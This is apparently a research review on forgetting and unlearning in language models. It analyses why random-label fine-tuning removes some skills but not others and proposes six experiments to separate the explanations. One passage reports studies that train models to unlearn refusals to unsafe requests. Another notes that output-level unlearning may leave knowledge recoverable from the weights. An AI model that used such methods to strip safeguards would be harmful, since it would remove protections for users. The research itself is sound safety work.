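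The results at the three learning rates tested imply that halving the learning rate would double the time it takes to suppress the output but quadruple the time it takes to lose the representations. This suggests that a consistent push changes the output, while accumulated noise degrades the representations.

Two further tests support this. When Luo and colleagues stopped penalising tokens that the model had already made very unlikely, the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't causing the decay. When they pulled the weights back strongly enough towards their pre-trained values, the representations survived, but the output changed as quickly as before.

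The random-label experiment probably belongs to the early phase, when the model's outputs change but its internal representations remain. Random labels also keep adding noise after the model has stopped favouring any answer, so much longer runs might erase the information that the 2024 probes found. Nobody has tried this, and the existing runs used plain gradient descent, so the timing could be different.

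Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about 34 million weights, trained on passages that mixed English and French sentences. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it almost stopped writing French well before step 100. Its ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French began to fall only later. If they reintroduced French before this ability declined, the model recovered it almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps or more it relearned French about as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English. Results were similar with Turkish. In two models for writing code, they found the same gap between the two losses only in limited cases.

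### Depth as a possible explanation

The grammar suggests another reason why forgetting might generalise only on some tasks. A skill that depends on deeper structure, further from the visible words, may take longer to suppress. (Cheng and colleagues measured a different kind of depth, in the paths through the model.) Judging whether a sentence is grammatical might depend mostly on patterns near the surface, while answering a science question requires the model to combine meanings across the whole sentence. That would fit the results on CoLA and ARC Easy.

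This explanation fits other results less well. The harder ARC questions should need at least as much deep structure as the easy ones, but the model ended at chance on the harder set. No one has measured the depth of the 19 tasks, so one could easily assign each task a level after seeing its result.

In the grammar, depth also only delays suppression. All four levels disappeared from the output, though the time this took differed roughly fivefold between the lowest and the highest. A delay could explain why a task was still above chance when the random-label run ended, but then more training should bring it closer to chance, and on ARC Easy it didn't. The bilingual experiment doesn't test the explanation, because it compared two languages rather than different levels of structure.

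The largest gap is that Luo and colleagues restricted the data rather than randomising labels. Their fine-tuning sequences still follow consistent rules, whereas random labels follow no rule and directly contradict the skill.

One of their smaller experiments, in which they replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, comes closer to contradicting what the model had learned. At first, the model could predict only from the levels below the change. It then relearned the changed level and those above it. Changing the lowest level did the most damage and took the longest to repair. If random labels worked like this, the effect would depend on which level the training disrupts and how much else relies on that level. But the replacement rules were consistent, so the model could learn them, and the experiment did not establish whether the model had lost the old ones.

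### Losing track of the task

A model may also lose access to a skill because it no longer identifies which prompts call for that skill. To answer a prompt, the model has to infer which task the prompt calls for and then carry it out. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning can disturb this inference while leaving the skill in place, so a different prompt may bring the skill back.

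In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting using *function vectors*. A function vector combines the average outputs of the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that matter most when the model does a task. They fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks and concluded that forgetting comes mainly from a shift in which function a prompt activates, rather than from the model overwriting the function.

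Some of the lost performance returned without deliberate repair. After two tasks, Llama 2's score on counting objects had fallen to 67% of its original value, but two tasks later it had risen to 122%. Forgetting was strongly related to the similarity between tasks' function vectors, but only loosely related to the similarity between their ordinary representations. This is a reason to doubt that total variance alone can predict how far forgetting spreads.

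One of their results is hard to explain with a simple version of task inference. If a model can still do a task but fails to identify it, a few examples in the prompt should help. But in all 12 combinations of model and task sequence in their main comparison, performance fell more with five examples in the prompt than with none. For Llama 2 after a series of classification tasks, the average drop was 19.6 points with examples and 4.5 without. The training may have damaged the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which would hide any help they gave in identifying the task.

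Under task inference, a model trained on random labels could learn to guess whenever it sees a certain kind of question. The guessing should generalise best when new questions closely resemble the trained ones, which might explain the correlation with low variance. But task inference doesn't explain why training on science questions would make the model guess on entailment while still answering science questions well.

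### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge remains by trying to recover it. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

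Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and those from the end of training to 96%. The facts were invented, so learning one person's birthday couldn't help the model work out another's. The model must therefore have kept the answers and lost only the ability to produce them on request, which Zheng and colleagues call *spurious forgetting*.

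This is better evidence of retention than most probes provide, but the same test would be weaker evidence for a skill. If a model retrained on 500 entailment questions does well on 500 others, it may have recovered the old skill or learned it again. Comparing how quickly it improves with how quickly a model that never had the skill does would help to show which happened.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for this kind of collapse, also based on experiments with facts. In their main experiment, the new facts used a different set of answers from some of the old ones. Early in fine-tuning, the old facts' representations all moved in the same direction, towards the new answers. The model stopped recalling the old facts, but the differences between their representations remained. When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the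 change in the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline.

They tested the idea in OLMo 2, a pre-trained model with about a billion weights, by removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of equal size did nothing. Without this edit, recall recovered during further training on arbitrary facts about invented people, but not during further training on facts about real products, where the kind of product was a clue to the manufacturer.

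A shared shift of this kind could cause a model's general preference for "yes" or "no" on tasks with fixed answers. The weak overall relationship between answer format and forgetting suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

### What is fragile

If these results carry over to skills, the fragility explanation needs to change. Entailment may be easy to disrupt because the connection between the model's knowledge of entailment and its answer breaks easily, even if the knowledge itself does not. The weight-noise experiments can't distinguish fragile knowledge from a fragile connection because they measured output. A model with a weak connection would fail under noise even if its representations still held the answer.

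This version also fits the idea that random labels mostly undo what the first round of fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning may have supplied the connection for entailment, while pre-training had already supplied it for common science questions. But accuracy on some tasks fell below the pre-trained level, so random labels must sometimes also disrupt connections made in pre-training.

Training against a model's internal representations might remove more of a skill than training against its output. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that training against the output stopped a model from recalling hazardous facts but not from recognising them in multiple-choice questions, while training against the representations removed both abilities. Random-label fine-tuning acts on the output. If the model then guesses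 on new entailment questions, the developer has changed what users get from it, but someone with access to the weights could probably still recover the correct answers.

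## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Six experiments would help separate the four explanations, and most would require small changes to the procedure that Zhang and colleagues used. No one appears to have published any of them in full, though several studies come close.

### Why more tasks would not be enough

The obvious alternative is to repeat the 2024 comparison on more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

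*n* = 3 + (2.80 / artanh *r*)²

tasks. For a correlation of 0.5, artanh *r* is 0.549 and the study needs about 29. With 19 tasks, the chance of detecting it is only about 59%.

Comparing 29 tasks could show that confidence is related to forgetting, but not that it causes it, because task properties tend to vary together. The entailment tasks, for instance, come from GLUE and SuperGLUE and use a few fixed answers. The model may also have small margins on them and represent their questions in a tight cluster.

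Suppose confidence correlates with forgetting at 0.5 (ignoring the sign), and variance has no effect of its own but correlates with confidence at 0.7. Variance will then correlate with forgetting at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and look like a second, weaker cause. After statistically adjusting for variance, the correlation between confidence and forgetting drops to 0.38, which takes about 53 tasks to detect. Showing that confidence is the better predictor takes about 166 tasks. Adjusting for answer format and dataset source as well would usually take even more.

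A high correlation can also depend on a single case. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), an image model that was made to unlearn tigers also lost accuracy on 25 other classes, and the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.76 with similarity to tigers. Most of that correlation came from lions, where accuracy dropped by 75%.

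In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) directly varied the suspected cause, which is how closely a model's representations of different topics are entangled. They trained six language models of 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text. They confined what each model learned from biology articles to a small part of the network, for a share of the training steps that differed between models. The larger the share, the further apart the model represented biology and other topics. They then applied three unlearning methods to biology in every model. When the models had forgotten the same amount of biology, the damage to other topics was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the least separated one under two of the methods, and about three quarters as large under the third.

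The data and the methods were the same for all six models, so neither explains the difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other things besides the separation between topics. They also measured damage to other knowledge rather than how far forgetting spreads within one skill. But researchers could use a similar approach to produce several models that differ in how spread out their representations of the same task are.

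### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | Fragile capabilities | Dataset quality and format | Confidence | Spread of representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight noise | Noise damages the same tasks as random labels | No clear prediction | Noise damages the same tasks, but the match disappears among tasks with equal margins | Noise damages different tasks |
| 2. Two answer formats | Equal forgetting in both | More forgetting with yes/no answers | More forgetting in the format with smaller margins | More forgetting in the format with the tighter cluster |
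| 3. Equalised datasets | Task differences remain | Task differences shrink, and added errors change forgetting | Task differences remain, and added errors matter only if they lower margins | Task differences remain |
| 4. Equal confidence | Task differences remain | Task differences remain | Task differences mostly disappear | Task differences remain |
| 5. Gradient similarity | Similarity does not predict forgetting | Similarity is highest between questions that share a cue or answer word | Starting margins predict forgetting better than similarity does | Low variance goes with high similarity, which predicts forgetting |
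| 6. Margins on new questions | Margins scatter in both directions | Margins shift towards one answer word | Margins fall about equally on all tasks | Margins fall further on tasks with low variance |

A real result would probably lie between these predictions. For example, if the difference between tasks shrank by half when confidence was equal, confidence would explain about half of the difference and something else would explain the rest.

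### Weight noise and answer formats

The first experiment would compare training on random labels with adding random noise to the weights. Researchers would start from the same fine-tuned model, move the weights equally far in both cases and score both resulting models on the same test questions, so only the direction of the weight change would differ.

The second round of the 2024 experiment moved the weights so little that noise of the same size will probably have no effect. That result would count against the strict version of fragility, but it would leave no ranking of tasks to compare. A further run should increase the noise until it lowers average accuracy as much as random labels do. If some tasks are simply easier to disrupt, the ranking of tasks under noise should then match the ranking under random labels.

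Researchers would also need to measure how far the weights moved, because rounding may have shortened the distance. Zhang and colleagues trained in half precision, which stores each weight in 16 bits. Even in the finer of the two common 16-bit formats, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.000015. A second-round step, spread evenly over nearly 7 billion weights, would change each one by about a billionth. Unless the software also kept a more precise copy of the weights, rounding would have discarded most of such a step. First-round steps could be 30 times larger, so they would have lost less. This difference might be why the model kept part of what it had just learned on some tasks. Repeating a few runs in full precision would show whether rounding had this effect.

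The second experiment would keep the questions the same and change the answer format, for example by using a yes/no version of ARC Easy. Researchers would train two copies of the model on random labels, one in each format, and test both copies in both formats. This would also show whether forgetting carries over from one format to the other.

*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) includes a similar comparison, in which models sort the same customer messages into categories that have either descriptive names or arbitrary codes. On one dataset, a model retrained without examples of certain categories still sorted 21% to 32% of the messages from those categories correctly when the categories had names, and none when they had codes. The results of unlearning differed much less between names and codes. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.55 to 0.59 for progress with names and 0.60 to 0.61 with codes. Codes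 did not make unlearning easy on a second dataset either.

Translating a question also changes its form but keeps its content. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tests the unlearning of facts and stereotypes translated into ten languages. Forgetting carried over unevenly between languages, and similarity in syntax was the best predictor of how much carried over.

### Equal datasets and equal confidence

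In the third experiment, researchers would give every task the same number of training questions, equal shares of each answer and at least 1,000 test questions with a checked answer key. They would have to replace tasks with very small test sets, such as CB. They would then mislabel, for example, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the first-round training questions and leave the answer key correct. They don't need to test errors in the answer key, because the earlier formula already gives their effect.

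Errors in the training labels should also lower the model's confidence. If forgetting increases with the error rate, researchers would have to check whether it increases more than the drop in confidence alone would predict.

They could also plant a cue, such as a word that occurs only in correct answers, and test the model on questions with and without it. This would show whether random labels remove the cue, the skill or both. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, analyse a related case mathematically. Their small network can classify its inputs by a shortcut or by a more complex pattern. If the forget set is a share ε of the data, training on random labels brings the strength of the shortcut relative to the pattern to

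(1 − ε) / 2ε

The ratio is 9.5 when ε is 5%, so the network still relies mainly on the shortcut. In a network retrained without the forget set, the ratio falls to zero. This difference makes it doubtful that random labels mostly remove shallow cues. But the network has only three inputs, and the retained data favour the complex pattern by design.

The fourth experiment changes how long the first round lasts. Researchers could end that round for each task when the task's average margin on validation questions reaches 2, then run the same number of forgetting steps on every task. The distributions of margins should also match across tasks, since a task with margins split evenly between 0 and 4 will lose accuracy sooner than one where every margin is 2, even though both have the same average.

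It would be even better to train the model on each task to several levels of confidence and compare the results within that task. Keeping the questions, format and dataset the same avoids most of the problem of correlated predictors. With 19 tasks, a simple test would be significant at the 5% level if greater confidence reduced forgetting on at least 15 of them. Tasks where accuracy ends at chance at every confidence level would need a finer measure, such as the number of steps taken to reach chance.

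Two groups have done something close to this, but with knowledge rather than skills. Krishnan and colleagues varied how many biographies of each invented person their models saw. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied how a model learns knowledge before unlearning it, and pointed out that earlier work usually treated the trained model as fixed.

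### Gradient similarity and margins

The fifth experiment measures the similarity between the gradients of trained and new questions, and tests whether it predicts forgetting better than total variance does. The model and the training stay the same. Comparing every trained question with every new one would take a lot of memory, because each gradient has nearly 7 billion entries. Researchers can instead compare each new question's gradient with the average gradient of the trained questions, which needs only two gradients in memory at a time. They should repeat the measurement after each round, since fine-tuning may change the similarities.

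Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, develop a related measure called *leverage*. It resembles gradient similarity but discounts directions in which the retained data already constrain the model. They study GradDiff, a method that makes the model worse on the forget set while training it on the retained data. With one forgotten example in linear regression, the output on another example differs from that of a retrained model by

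*a* × *k*_new × *e* / (1 − *a* × *k*_self)

where *a* is the strength of forgetting and *e* is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The leverage of the forgotten example is *k*_self on itself and *k*_new on the other example. If *a* is 0.1, *e* is 1 and *k*_self is 5, the output shifts by 0.4 when *k*_new is 2 and not at all when it is 0.

The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for neural networks, where Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail checked it on image classifiers. Researchers can calculate leverage before unlearning. The formula would have to be adapted for random labels, but it could then predict how much each new science question should change. Its predictions could usefully be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues' circuit-based difficulty score, which is also available in advance.

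The time a model took to learn something may be a poor substitute for these measures. By the scaling rule that fits Luo and colleagues' results, each higher level of their artificial grammar took about six times as long to learn in pre-training as the level below it. But each higher level took only about 1.7 times as long to suppress.

The comparison with variance should cover several layers. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, measured how tightly Llama 3 groups questions that need the same skill. For each layer, they found the smallest box containing the activations for every mathematics question, and another for every programming question. The boxes were smaller in deeper layers, and in the last layer a box could hold all the mathematics questions without any programming ones. Using such boxes to block answers that needed an unwanted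 skill cut performance on that skill by more than 80% in most tests, without changing the weights.

The sixth experiment only requires researchers to record the margin on every new question before and after forgetting. On yes/no tasks, this separates a loss of skill from a new preference for one word. Let *y* be the average change in margin where "yes" is right and *n* the average change where "no" is right. Then

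loss of skill = −(*y* + *n*) / 2

shift towards "yes" = (*y* − *n*) / 2

If the margins rise by 1 on the "yes" questions and fall by 5 on the "no" questions, the model's skill has fallen by 2 and its preference for "yes" has risen by 3. Accuracy alone cannot separate these changes, or show whether the margins on ARC Easy shrank without crossing zero, as the margin calculation suggests they might have. Zhang and colleagues followed confidence on individual questions, but only to find the order in which the model forgot and relearned them.

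### How earlier training changes unlearning

All six experiments start from a fine-tuned model, and the order in which a model learned things can affect what it later forgets. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, using five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on the same data in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, depending on the copy. They then trained every copy to unlearn the refusals, using the same settings.

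In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by these amounts:

| Stage in which the model learned to refuse | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| First | 14.9 |
| Second | 7.2 |
| Third | 8.2 |
| Last | 2.9 |

Forgetting was slowest when unlearning came straight after learning. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect* and count one exception among 15 combinations of model and method. Their table of scores seems to contain two, but the pattern is clear with either count. The order also affected other abilities. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by as much as 20 points between orders.

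In the 2024 experiment, the model learns the task in the first round, immediately before the second round meant to remove it, so the recency effect may be another reason it kept part of what it had just learned on the in-between tasks. The recency effect is compatible with Chew and colleagues' finding that newly added facts are easier to remove than pre-trained ones, because Yu and colleagues compared only stages of fine-tuning with each other.

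The order of training also affected whether forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded openings that agreed to help. They then made it unlearn one of the two openings. The other opening also became much less likely in only two of the six training orders, those in which the model had learned the targeted opening first. The experiment tested particular wordings rather than a skill, but it shows that the same data and method can produce narrow or broad forgetting.

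Tasks on which the model is equally confident may also respond differently to unlearning. Among the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some copies made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged during it. The fourth experiment should therefore bring tasks to the same margin in more than one way, for example with a short first round at a high learning rate and a long first round at a low one.

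Yu and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that gradient ascent widens the gap between two models that learned the same data in different orders. In the directions that the forget set covers, each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.05, a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.11 after 50 steps and 1.3 after 100.

This result doesn't apply directly to random labels. Gradient ascent pushes each model away from a target, but training on a shared set of random labels pulls both models towards the same target. In the same linear calculation, the difference between the models would be multiplied by 0.95 at each step and would nearly vanish after 100 steps. Both models would then respond alike to the trained questions. But they would still differ in directions that the forget set doesn't cover, and those differences can affect their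 answers to new questions.

### Running the experiments

Researchers should therefore also vary the first round. One version would omit it and train the pre-trained model directly on random labels. Another would insert training on unrelated text between the two rounds, so that the task is no longer the last thing the model learned before the random labels. If ARC Easy still resists forgetting and RTE still ends at chance in every version, the first round isn't the reason they differ.

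Each version also needs several random seeds. When Yu and colleagues repeated their runs on one Qwen model with four seeds, the results were close for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily diverged. Dolgova and colleagues compare sets of runs because a feature that one trained model uses may not appear in another. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of five points, the averages of two sets of five runs will differ by more than about six points only 5% of the time by chance, so sets of five would be enough to check the 18-point anomaly on MultiNLI. Researchers should report every run, rather than the best of three for each experiment, as Li and colleagues did.

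The most suitable models in 2026 are probably the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could count how often the facts behind each science question occur in the pre-training text, which isn't possible with Llama 2. They could also repeat the experiments on earlier checkpoints, where the model is less confident. Jha and colleagues have used OLMo models to study the unlearning of memorised text. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, also come with data and checkpoints but are weaker, so their accuracy would start near chance on more tasks.

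The computing time is manageable for small models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models in four stages that presented about 81,000 examples in total. On four H100 processors, this took about two hours for a model with a billion weights and 12 hours for one with 8 billion. Testing 19 tasks with two versions of the first round and five seeds would take 190 runs, each with a full second round that presents 100,000 randomly labelled examples. At the same speed and on the same hardware, the second rounds would take about three weeks for the smaller model and four months for the larger. The real times should be lower, because multiple-choice answers are much shorter than most of Yu and colleagues' training texts.
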